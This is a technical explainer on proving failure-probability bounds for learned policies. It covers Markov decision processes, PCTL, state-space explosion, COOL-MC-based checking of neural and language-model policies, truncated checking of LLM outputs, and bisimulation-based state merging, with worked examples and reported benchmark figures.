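# Abstraction and state-space reduction for verifying large learned policies

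## What does it take to prove that a learned policy is safe?

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training instead of from a programmer. It is now usually a neural network that repeatedly takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. Simulating many runs gives an estimate of how often the policy fails. Probabilistic verification instead aims to prove that the probability of failure in a given model of the environment stays below a stated number. Its methods come from probabilistic model checking, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace back to work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s.

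A direct calculation has to cover every situation the policy can bring about, and the number of situations soon becomes too large for any computer to handle. Researchers working on large policies therefore often replace the system with a smaller model and try to show that a proof about the model also holds for the original system.

### From an environment to a Markov chain

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the policy can do in that state. A Markov decision process (MDP) models the environment as a set of states, at least one of them initial, and a set of actions. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available in it, the MDP gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to each next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters. Labels mark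 the states of interest, such as "unsafe" or "goal".

Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, use the example of a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the last roll of the die. The die supplies the probabilities, and the players have a real choice only when it shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit.

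A policy $\pi$ settles such choices. It gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP shrinks to the induced Markov chain, with transition probabilities

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

Analysing the MDP gives the best or worst result that any policy could achieve, so verifying a particular learned policy means working on its induced chain. In the orchard game, the policy that Volk and colleagues computed to maximise the chance of winning collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.77. A policy aimed at collecting the cherries does so with probability 0.91, but that figure doesn't apply when the first policy is the one in use.

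In a much smaller example, a warehouse robot stands at a junction, and its policy sends it into the left or right aisle with probability 0.5 each. In either aisle, it crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise reaches its goal. The induced chain has five states: start, left aisle, right aisle, crash and goal. A run that reaches crash or goal stays there.

### Computing the failure probability

The failure probability is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, or of reaching one within a stated number of steps. That number of steps is the horizon. Write $p_k(s)$ for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from state $s$. Then

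$$p_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not unsafe and } k = 0,\\ \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The failure probability is 1 if the run is already in an unsafe state and 0 if it is in a safe state with no steps left. Otherwise, it is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is.

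For the robot, $p_0$ is 1 at crash and 0 everywhere else. With one step allowed, each aisle gets $p_1 = 0.02$, but the start still has 0, because no crash is one step away from it. With two steps the start gets

$$p_2(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.02.$$

The failure probability stays at 0.02 for longer horizons because every run has ended by then. The horizon is still part of the claim. A proof that this robot doesn't crash within a single step would be correct but useless, because its crashes happen later.

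*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) states the verification problem as showing that, for a given horizon $k$ and threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$, the bound $p_k(s) \le p_{\text{safe}}$ holds for every initial state $s$, not just on average across them.

Requirements like this are usually stated precisely in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson proposed for Markov chains in 1994 and Bianco and de Alfaro extended to MDPs a year later. In PCTL, a state formula is true or false in a single state ("this state is unsafe"), and a path formula is true or false of a whole run ("the run eventually reaches an unsafe state", written $F\,\text{unsafe}$, or $F^{\le k}\,\text{unsafe}$ with a horizon). The operator $P$ turns a path formula into a state formula by attaching a bound to its probability. For example, $P_{\le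 0.05}[F\,\text{crash}]$ is true at the robot's start and $P_{\le 0.01}[F\,\text{crash}]$ is false. Formulas can also be nested. $P_{\ge 0.98}[F\,(P_{\le 0}[F\,\text{crash}])]$ requires that, with probability at least 0.98, the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer crash, which is also true at the start.

The probability itself is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Strict PCTL cannot express a request for it, but model checkers compute it, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) calls such a request a "PCTL query".

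### Too many states

Each extra step of the horizon requires one more pass over the chain, so the work grows only in proportion to $k$. The difficulty is the number of states, which is the product of the numbers of values that the state variables can take. Ten variables with ten values each give $10^{10}$ states, and an eleventh such variable raises the number to $10^{11}$. Storing one eight-byte probability for each of the $10^{10}$ states takes 80 gigabytes, not counting the transitions.

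Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate how the number of states grows in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, using a model of professors answering a poll. Each professor is away, answering or done, so $N$ professors give $3^N$ states, or about half a million for twelve professors and 3.5 billion for twenty. They rewrote the recursion as array arithmetic for graphics processors and got very large speedups on this model, but the number of states still grows exponentially.

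*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), about a toolset for mostly non-probabilistic models, reports that such tools can explicitly generate and reduce state spaces on the order of $10^{10}$ states. Compressed representations can go further when a model is regular. Volk and colleagues fit the orchard game's 44,954 transitions into a decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated structure only once, with 946 nodes. But nothing in ordinary training pushes a network's choices towards that kind of regularity, so it would be unwise to count on it. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) notes that model checkers slow down badly once a chain no longer fits in memory.

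In many control problems, a verifier cannot enumerate the states. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so even a pendulum with two state variables has infinitely many states. The verifier then has to treat whole regions of states at once, which leads to the second difficulty.

### What a network does over a region

A verifier can find the policy's action in a single state by evaluating the network once, but for a region it needs bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in that region. Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z,0)$.

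A two-unit network illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the output is $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals the absolute value of $x$ and so ranges from 0 to 1. The simplest way to bound the output is to bound each unit separately and add the bounds. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so this gives a range of 0 to 2, which is correct but twice as wide as necessary because the method ignores the fact that both units cannot be large together. Splitting the region at $x = 0$ gives the exact range, since one unit is always zero in each half. But $n$ units that can switch on or off within a region can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. The general problem is NP-hard, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

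In practice, the tools do far better than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the leading tools combine fast bounds with repeated splitting. The best of them settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which covered small changes to anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values. Three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs, within a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed those questions, answering one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some were left unanswered.

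Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The best tool settled 63 per cent of 60 questions about image classifiers, 36 of which were chosen because an earlier attempt had run for over 100 seconds or timed out. Only one benchmark in the competition had properties that must hold across an entire state space. Its networks had two to six state variables and only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, far fewer than 138 million. Those sizes reflect what people entered, and because three tools solved the whole benchmark, it doesn't show how large a network the tools can handle.

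### One decision or a whole run

All of these competition results concern a single pass through a network, which for a policy means checking one decision. A typical property is that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses "forward", for any sensor reading within a given error of the true one. Such checks need no model of the environment, which is a large part of why they scale.

Whole runs differ from single decisions because each action changes the state in which the policy chooses next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that a policy can withstand sensor noise at every step and still fail over a long run. The warehouse robot is a simpler example. Neither aisle is worse than the other, so its decision at the junction passes a check, but it still crashes on 2 per cent of its trips. Over 50 independent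 trips, the chance of at least one crash is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent. Getting either figure requires a calculation over whole runs that includes the environment's probabilities.

Bounds on single decisions can still help verify whole runs over a continuous state space. A verifier can bound the network's outputs on one region, work out which regions the next state may fall in, and repeat the process there until it reaches the horizon. Any looseness in the bounds can build up from step to step.

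### Proving things about a smaller model

An abstraction is a smaller model in which each state stands for a set of states of the concrete system, meaning the policy and environment model before any simplification. For example, we can divide the warehouse floor into large square tiles. The concrete state is the robot's exact position, and the abstract state is the tile it is on. An arrow links one tile to another whenever some position on the first can lead to the second. Every route the robot can take appears as a path of arrows, but some paths match no route. The robot may always enter a certain tile near the left edge, while only positions near the right edge lead to the stairwell. The arrows then include a path through that tile to the stairwell, even though the robot can never follow it.

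An abstraction like this is called an over-approximation because it allows everything the concrete system can do and possibly more. If no path of arrows reaches the stairwell, the robot cannot reach it, but if some path does, the robot may or may not be able to reach it.

When outcomes are probabilistic, the abstraction must treat every state in a group as if it were the worst one. Suppose the warehouse also has a loading bay that this policy never enters, where the robot would crash with probability 0.10. A coarse abstraction that groups the bay with the two aisles assigns 0.10 to the whole group, so its upper bound on the failure probability is 0.10, although the true probability is 0.02. That bound is enough to prove that the robot meets a requirement of at most 0.2, but not that it meets a requirement of at most 0.05, which it also does.

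An abstraction is sound when every bound it proves also holds for the concrete system. Using the group's average crash probability, about 0.047, would give a smaller number, but it would not be sound because a robot that starts in the bay would crash more than twice as often.

Bacci and Parker set out conditions that make an abstraction of a neural policy sound. Wherever an action can take a concrete state, the abstract successor must contain the result. The abstraction's lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action must hold for every concrete state in the group. The abstract initial states must cover all the concrete ones, and a group counts as unsafe if even one of its members is. Under these conditions, for every concrete state $s$ in an abstract state $\hat s$,

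$$p_k(s) \le \hat p_k(\hat s),$$

where $\hat p_k(\hat s)$ is the largest failure probability within $k$ steps that the abstraction allows. The reason is an induction on the horizon. With no steps left, the inequality follows from the labels. With more steps left, whatever the concrete system does next is among the moves the abstraction allows, and the inequality already holds for the states it can land in. The maximum over all allowed moves therefore cannot be smaller than the true value.

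A low abstract bound proves that the policy is safe, but a high bound doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because the grouping of states may be too coarse. Finer groups tighten the bound but bring back states that the abstraction was meant to remove. Researchers manage this tradeoff in three main ways: they merge only states that behave alike, start with a coarse model and refine it where it is too loose, or verify the system in parts.

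### Three meanings of "large"

Claims about verifying "large" policies are easy to misread, because "large" can refer to the number of network parameters, state variables or reachable states. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used language models as policies, including one with 7 billion parameters, on small tasks such as crossing a frozen lake of 16 cells. Their tool gives the model a text description of each reachable state and reads the action from its reply, without analysing the weights. A bigger network makes each query slower but doesn't increase the number of possible states.

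A policy may also reach only a small fraction of the states that the state variables describe. If the warehouse robot's state has ten more variables for the stock on ten shelves, with ten levels each, it can take fifty billion values. But if the stock never changes during a trip, the robot still reaches only five of those states from any one starting stock. The tool COOL-MC therefore builds only the part of the MDP that a given policy can reach, which, according to *COOL-MC* (2026), can be substantially smaller than the whole.

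Conversely, the pendulum policy that Bacci and Parker study is small, with two state variables and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but its starting region alone contains infinitely many states. A method that lists states one by one can handle the language model on the lake but not the pendulum. A verification method should therefore be judged on each of the three kinds of size separately, because success with one is little evidence of success with the other two.

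## How large a policy can be checked with no reduction at all?

If a policy reaches few enough states, a verifier can list them all and compute the failure probability without merging or approximating anything. It makes sense to try this first because the method works on any kind of network and, apart from a small numerical error in the solver, gives the model's true failure probability rather than a bound that may be loose. The main tool for this is COOL-MC, which connects trained policies to the model checker Storm.

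### Building the chain one query at a time

The user supplies a model of the environment, normally in the PRISM modelling language. A PRISM model is a short list of rules. Each rule names an action, the condition under which it is available and the probabilities of its outcomes. A page or two of rules can describe billions of states, and nobody has to write those states out. *COOL-MC*, the 2022 paper that introduced the tool, calls its way of building the induced chain "on the fly":

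1. Start in the initial state.
2. Give the state to the policy and read off the chosen action.
3. Use the rules to find every state that this action can lead to, and add those states and their probabilities to the chain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until there are none left.

COOL-MC leaves out of the chain any state that the policy's chosen actions can't reach. If the warehouse robot's policy never turns towards the loading bay, the tool doesn't build states for the bay or for anything reachable only through it. The tool can also stop exploring at states that determine the result, such as a crash, because nothing that happens afterwards changes the result.

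The procedure ends only if the policy reaches finitely many states. Volk and colleagues warn that a counter that grows without limit can keep the exploration running forever. They also stress that the test for whether a state is new must account for everything relevant. If the description of a state omits something that affects the future, the tool treats two different situations as one and gets the probabilities wrong. If the description includes irrelevant details, the tool stores the same situation many times.

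Storm takes over once the chain is complete. For a property with a horizon, it can use the step-by-step calculation from the previous section. Without a horizon, it needs the probability $x(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. This is 1 if $s$ is unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state is reachable from $s$. For every other state,

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,x(s').$$

That gives a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

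COOL-MC never inspects the network's weights, so the number of layers and the type of network don't matter.

When the network's highest-scoring action isn't available in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. The result therefore holds for the network together with this rule, and it may not hold for a robot whose software handles unavailable actions differently.

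### What the queries cost

Since COOL-MC queries the policy once per reachable state, the total time is roughly

$$\text{time} \approx \text{reachable states} \times \text{time per query}.$$

Network size affects the total time only through the time per query. With a million reachable states and one second per query, the queries take about 11.6 days. Queries for states already found don't depend on each other, so a machine that could answer a thousand at once would need about 17 minutes.

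Small networks answer far faster than that. The 2022 experiments, which ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, included these tasks:

| Task | States in the full MDP | States in the policy's chain | Time to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 s |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 s |
| Avoiding obstacles, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s |
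| Avoiding obstacles, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s |
| Avoiding obstacles, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s |

On the obstacle grids, building took 2 to 3 milliseconds per state. Solving the equations for the 10×10 grid took another 226 seconds.

Some policies shrink the problem far more than others. The taxi policy reaches 3 per cent of the states in its MDP, while the obstacle policy reaches 93 per cent. The state counts for the obstacle grids suggest why. A 10×10 grid has 100 cells, so there are exactly $100^3$, or one million, ways to place an agent and two obstacles on it. The other two grids fit the same formula. The agent controls only its own position and the obstacles keep moving whatever it does, so every arrangement eventually occurs. A policy can reduce the number of states reached through its own choices, but not the number reached through randomness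 in the environment.

Even there, following a single policy helped. The full MDP for the 10×10 grid has about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. The policy's chain keeps only one action per state and has 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. On the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC still built the chain in under two hours, but Storm failed to check its 89 million transitions.

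So memory set the limit in these tests, at somewhere between two and three million states. More memory would raise the limit, but the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, so a hundred times the memory would allow a grid only about twice as wide.

### Policies that choose at random

Much of the saving depends on the policy being deterministic. Many training methods produce a policy that assigns probabilities to actions with the softmax function,

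$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}},$$

where $z_a(s)$ is the network's score for action $a$ in state $s$. An exponential is never zero, so every available action gets some probability, however small. If any sequence of actions can lead to a state, the policy may reach that state too, and the chain has as many states as the full MDP.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the effect on a smaller version of the obstacle task. The randomising policy reached all 15,625 states of the MDP, and the analysis took 1,325 seconds. When they followed only the most probable action in each state, the chain had 625 states and the analysis took 1.5 seconds. The larger chain doesn't explain the whole difference, because Storm built and checked the full MDP without a policy in 2 seconds. Nearly all of the 1,325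 seconds must have gone into querying the policy and assembling the chain piece by piece. Gross and Spieker think better engineering could speed this up, but the chain would still have 15,625 states.

A result for the deterministic version of a policy may not hold for the randomising policy. In the obstacle task, both versions had a collision probability of 0.84. But in a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the collision probability was 0 for the deterministic version and 1 for the randomising policy. The property set no limit on the number of steps, which probably explains the gap. If a policy makes a fatal move with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance that it has done so within 5,000 steps is over 99 per cent. Anyone who checks only the smaller chain, that of the deterministic policy, should also deploy that policy.

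### Recent applications

The uses of COOL-MC published in 2026 are well within these limits. In the platelet study, also titled *COOL-MC*, the policy decides how many blood platelets a regional blood bank should order each weekday. Platelets keep for about five days, so the state records how many units of each age are in stock, along with the day of the week, the pending order and whether the next event is an order or a day's demand. Multiplying the ranges of these variables gives about 12 billion combinations. The stock limit and the model's rules exclude most of them, leaving 1,684,220 states that some policy could reach. The trained policy, a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, reaches only 5,209.

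From this chain, Storm computed a 2.9 per cent probability that the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day. In about half of those cases, the stock never fell below five units before it hit zero, so an alarm at that level would have given no warning. An average cost from simulation wouldn't show this.

The full MDP was small enough for Storm to solve, so the study could also compare the trained policy with the best possible one, which runs out with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. The trained policy is very far from optimal, which the smaller chain alone couldn't have shown. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) likewise uses an MDP of intensive care that Storm can check directly. These applications are good evidence that the method is practical, but they provide little evidence about its upper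 limit.

The weight-space study also used small models, with at most 16,496 states and policy networks with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the networks' weights directly as numbers, with no training on the task. In all 18 runs on three environments, checking with Storm showed that the first network written achieved the best possible probability of success.

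A harder requirement from the same study shows why whole runs are worth checking. A taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in just 37.9 per cent of the states and still met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states where they did no harm. The language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states but met the requirement with probability 0, a failure that one round of feedback from the model checker fixed.

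Results also failed to carry over between tasks. Of six networks that completed two taxi jobs with certainty, two never completed a third when the task was extended. The proof for two jobs was correct, but it did not cover any state after the second job.

### Language models as policies

In principle, the same construction works when the policy is a language model. Gross and colleagues define the policy under test as the language model together with the encoder that converts each state into a prompt and the parser that extracts an action from the reply.

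The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the chains had between 4 and 691 states. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, took 678 seconds for the chain of 691 states in the stock-trading task, or about one second per state. At that speed, a million states would take the 11.6 days estimated above.

Models that reason at length before answering are much slower. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest model in the study, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of the frozen-lake task, or about 15 minutes per state. At that rate, a million queries in sequence would take 28 years. On the stock-trading task, the same model hit the five-hour time limit. Faster hardware and parallel queries would help a lot, but the gap is large, since a small control network answers in milliseconds.

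Most of the policies also performed badly. On the frozen lake, where the ice often makes the agent slip sideways, four of the five language models fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral-7B, never fell in. Its chain had four states and ten transitions, the same counts that a policy of always answering "up" would produce. Under that policy, the agent pushes against the top edge and slides back and forth along the top row, which has no holes. Whether or not Mistral-7B did this, it never reaches the goal, because the shortest route passes through seven cells and its chain has only four states. A policy can therefore be safe without completing the task, so a proof of safety needs to be accompanied by a check that the policy reaches the goal.

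The study relies on several assumptions that matter in practice:

- **Fixed random seeds.** A language model normally samples its replies, so the same prompt can produce different actions. With a fixed seed, each prompt always gets the same reply, and the result applies only to that setting. Without it, the chain would need the probability of each action, which the software for running the models didn't provide.
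- **No memory.** The model sees a fresh prompt in every state and nothing of what happened earlier. An agent that keeps a record of its conversation can behave differently in the same situation, so the record has to be part of the state. If each step can add any of ten observations to it, there are ten billion possible records after ten steps.
- **A hand-written prompt and parser.** Different wording could produce a different policy. The parser also falls back on a default action when it can't read a reply. In one taxi run this affected two replies in a chain of only six states.

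These assumptions limit what the calculation applies to, but they don't make it wrong. Dropping the second would add the most work to checking, because the policy would then almost never return to a state it had already visited. This problem is most extreme in text generation.

### Checking the text itself

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the text so far. We can treat this as a Markov chain whose states are the texts written so far. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token continuations.

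*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that keeps only the most likely continuations. At each step it takes tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has taken $k$ tokens. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state, where generation stops. A separate program scores each text, for instance on whether its wording leans male or female, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

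Even so, the chains grow quickly. For the prompt "The player won because", with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$, generating five tokens with Mistral-7B produced 255,085 states. Building the chain took about 6.4 hours and checking it took another 7, on a server with 2 terabytes of memory. Gemma-7B, which is about the same size, produced 94 states for the same prompt and settings. The number of states depends mainly on how widely the model spreads its probability, and parameter count is again a poor predictor of it.

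The truncation also weakens the result. If every step keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability, the texts that survive $L$ steps hold at least $\alpha^L$ of it. The discarded share $d$ therefore satisfies

$$d \le 1 - \alpha^L.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and five tokens, up to $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 0.67, may be gone. We don't know what the discarded texts would have contained. Perhaps none of them would have had the property of interest, or perhaps all of them would. If $p$ is the true probability of reaching a text with the property and $\tilde p$ is the probability in the truncated chain, then

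$$\tilde p \le p \le \tilde p + d.$$

The probability LLMChecker reports is the lower bound. For Mistral-7B, it found a probability of 0.0365 that the text leans male. If each step kept only 0.8 of the probability, the true value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.71. The cap of 15 tokens can widen this range, because if the 15 most likely tokens at a step hold only half of the probability, LLMChecker discards the other half whatever the value of $\alpha$. Some other settings were looser still. A ten-token readability test used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, which guarantees keeping only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 per cent, of the probability, and less if the cap takes effect.

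This worst case may be far from what happened, because the last token kept at each step often takes the total well past $\alpha$. In one comparison with Gemma-2B over two tokens, raising the cap from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but the computed probability only from 0.004 to 0.005. Gross and colleagues correctly claim exact results only for the truncated process. But a lower bound can only show that a model breaks a safety requirement such as "the probability of harmful text is at most 0.01", not that the model meets it.

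The remedy is to measure and report the discarded probability. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb do this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), and prove an inequality like the one above for their own truncation rules. Their tool drops tokens with a probability below 0.5 per cent, whole texts below 0.01 per cent, and anything beyond 20 tokens. It keeps separate totals for what it dropped and for malformed text, which doesn't widen the interval because no continuation can repair it.

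Spieker and colleagues first tested a tiny model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. The best-trained version produced chains with an average of 18 states, and the tool discarded only 2.6 per cent of the probability on average. None of the plans it kept put the steps in the wrong order. The average probability of a misordered plan is therefore at most 0.026, although, as they point out, the result doesn't prove that the model never gets the order wrong. For a version trained on 1 per cent of the data, the tool discarded 86 per cent, so the bound is close to useless.

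Keeping more tokens helps only a little. With the best-trained version, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent reduced the discarded share from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. The remaining 1.9 per cent is spread over many very unlikely texts, and recovering it means building a state for each of them. Sampling more randomly makes this worse, for the same reason that randomising policies take a lot of computation to check.

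The second test used a model with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens that writes chemical formulas as text. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each prompt took about eight minutes to expand and 43 seconds to check. Among the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, complete formulas held only about 25 per cent of the probability, and two-thirds of that belonged to chemically impossible molecules. Truncation is much better suited to finding faults like this one, which required no upper bound, than to ruling them out.

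### Agents with hand-made states

An agent that plans, calls tools and reads the results can produce thousands of tokens in one task, far too many for this approach. The alternative is to ignore the exact text and describe the agent with a handful of hand-picked states, such as "planning" or "waiting for a tool". Counting how often recorded runs move from each state to each of the others gives a Markov chain that a model checker can analyze.

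Work in this direction is at an early stage. Among the studies collected in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), only ProbGuard treats safety probabilistically. It uses Markov chains with statistical bounds on what it learns from data. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, from outside the collection, which learns and checks an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. None of the collected studies checked an agent's plans against PCTL requirements with a tool like PRISM, though the survey considers this feasible and gives the example of requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without first authenticating be less than 0.01. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also applies Markov chains to the reliability of language-model agents.

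A chain of this kind is small enough for any model checker. But it is built from a sample of runs and from states that someone chose, so a proof about the chain may not hold for the agent. More data reduces the sampling error but doesn't help if the states are badly chosen.

Suppose an agent's first attempt at a task fails with probability 0.1. If it fails, the agent tends to repeat its mistake, so the second attempt fails with probability 0.9. The true probability of two failures in a row is 0.09. If the chain has a single state for both attempts, 100 runs will produce about 110 attempts and 19 failures, so the chain gives every attempt a failure probability of about 0.17. The probability of two failures is then $0.17^2$, or about 0.03, which is a third of the true value. If the requirement is that this probability be at most 0.05, the agent would pass the check but violate the requirement.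 The two attempts need separate states because their failure probabilities differ.

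## When does merging equivalent states make the problem smaller?

The agent model at the end of the previous section gave a wrong answer because it used one state for two attempts that fail at different rates. Merging is safe when the merged states agree on everything that can affect the result, a condition that bisimulation makes precise. Merging bisimilar states produces a smaller model with exactly the same failure probability as the original.

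### What makes two states equivalent

Suppose we divide the states of a Markov chain into classes, with each state in exactly one class. Write $P(s,C) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s,s')$ for the probability of moving from state $s$ into class $C$ in one step. The division is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class carry the same labels and satisfy

$$P(s,C) = P(t,C) \quad \text{for every class } C.$$

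Two states in the same class may lead to different states, as long as they lead to each class with the same probability. The quotient is the chain with one state for each class and these shared transition probabilities.

A state and its class satisfy the same PCTL formulas, including nested ones and those with a horizon. Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, in *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking* (2007), credit this result to Aziz and colleagues, who also proved the converse: if two states are not bisimilar, some PCTL formula is true in one and false in the other. Both results apply only to properties that the labels can express. A quotient that merges the warehouse robot's two aisles can't show how often the robot takes the left one. Labelling the aisles "left" and "right" would let us check this, but the aisles would no longer merge.

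In an MDP, the actions have to match as well. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) requires that for every action $a$ available in $s$ there is an action $b$ available in $t$, possibly with a different name, such that $P(s,a,C) = P(t,b,C)$ for every class $C$. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition in which $a$ and $b$ must be the same action. Under either definition, merging preserves the lowest and highest failure probabilities that any policy could achieve. This does not settle whether merging preserves the failure probability of one particular policy, which is the important question for neural policies.

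### Finding the classes by splitting

The standard algorithm, partition refinement, starts with classes that are too large and splits them only when it has to. For the warehouse robot, it works as follows:

1. Group the states by label. This gives {start, left aisle, right aisle}, {crash} and {goal}.
2. Pick a class, called the splitter, and compute each state's probability of moving into it. For {crash}, this is 0 at the start and 0.02 in both aisles, so the large class splits into {start} and {left aisle, right aisle}.
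3. Repeat with the other classes as splitters. Both aisles lead to {goal} with probability 0.98 and never lead to each other or back to the start, so they stay together.
4. Stop when no class splits any other.

The quotient has four states instead of five. The start leads to the merged aisle with probability 1, and the merged aisle leads to a crash with probability 0.02, so the failure probability is unchanged. The algorithm finds the smallest possible quotient because it splits a class only when necessary.

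Bisimulation keeps the start separate from the aisles even though its failure probability is also 0.02. A robot in an aisle may crash on its next step and a robot at the start can't, so the two differ on a requirement with a one-step horizon. Bisimulation has to preserve the result for every such requirement, including those nobody plans to check.

The fastest versions of the algorithm take $O(m \log n)$ time for a Markov chain with $n$ states and $m$ transitions, according to Wissmann, Dorsch and colleagues (2020) in *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement*. Their own algorithm takes $O((m+n)\log(m+n))$ for Segala systems, which are closely related to MDPs. The logarithm comes from a trick that Hopcroft published in 1971. When a class that has already served as a splitter breaks up, the algorithm can use every piece except the largest as a new splitter. Each piece it uses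 is at most half the size of the class it came from, so no state can be part of a splitter more than about $\log_2 n$ times. For the 12×12 obstacle grid from the previous section, which has almost three million states, that is about 21 times.

The order of the splitters also affects the speed. Splitting by a large class may waste work, because its own pieces would have produced the same splits later. Mohagheghi and Salehi therefore use the smallest class first, which took at most half as long as a random order on most of their models. On the largest model of a protocol for assigning network addresses, the time fell from 13.3 to 2.3 seconds.

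### What merging saves in practice

Katoen and colleagues measured whether merging pays for itself. They compared the time to check a chain directly with the time to merge its states and then check the quotient. These are some of their larger cases:

| Model | Merging | States before | States after | Time without merging | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous routing (Crowds) | ordinary | 2,464,168 | 221 | 20.6 s | 4.2 s |
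| Leader election | ordinary | 196,622 | 10 | 0.17 s | 0.18 s |
| File sharing, 4 clients | ordinary | 1,048,576 | 792 | 22 s | 10.2 s |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | ordinary | 308,800 | 18,501 | 0.8 s | 3.0 s |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | for one property | 308,800 | 2,159 | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
| Polling server, 15 stations | for one property | 737,280 | 45 | 32.1 s | 0.6 s |

Merging often reduces the number of states far more than the checking time. In the leader election model, it reduces 196,622 states to 10 but saves no time, because checking the original chain takes only a few passes. A smaller chain can also be slower to solve. For one long-run property of a workstation cluster, the merged chain had half as many states, but checking it took 130 milliseconds instead of 3.6, because the iterative solver needed about a hundred times as many rounds to converge. Merging helps most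 when the analysis is slow. When the property included a limit on the number of messages, checking a Crowds model of 42,318 states took 86 minutes directly and 0.16 seconds with merging.

"For one property" in the table means that the algorithm starts from a coarser grouping. If the only question is whether a run ever reaches an unsafe state, the other labels don't matter, so we can begin with three classes: the states where failure is certain, those where it is impossible, and the rest. On the polling server, ordinary merging removed no states, while this version reduced 737,280 states to 45. The quotient is valid only for the chosen property and others built from the same classes.

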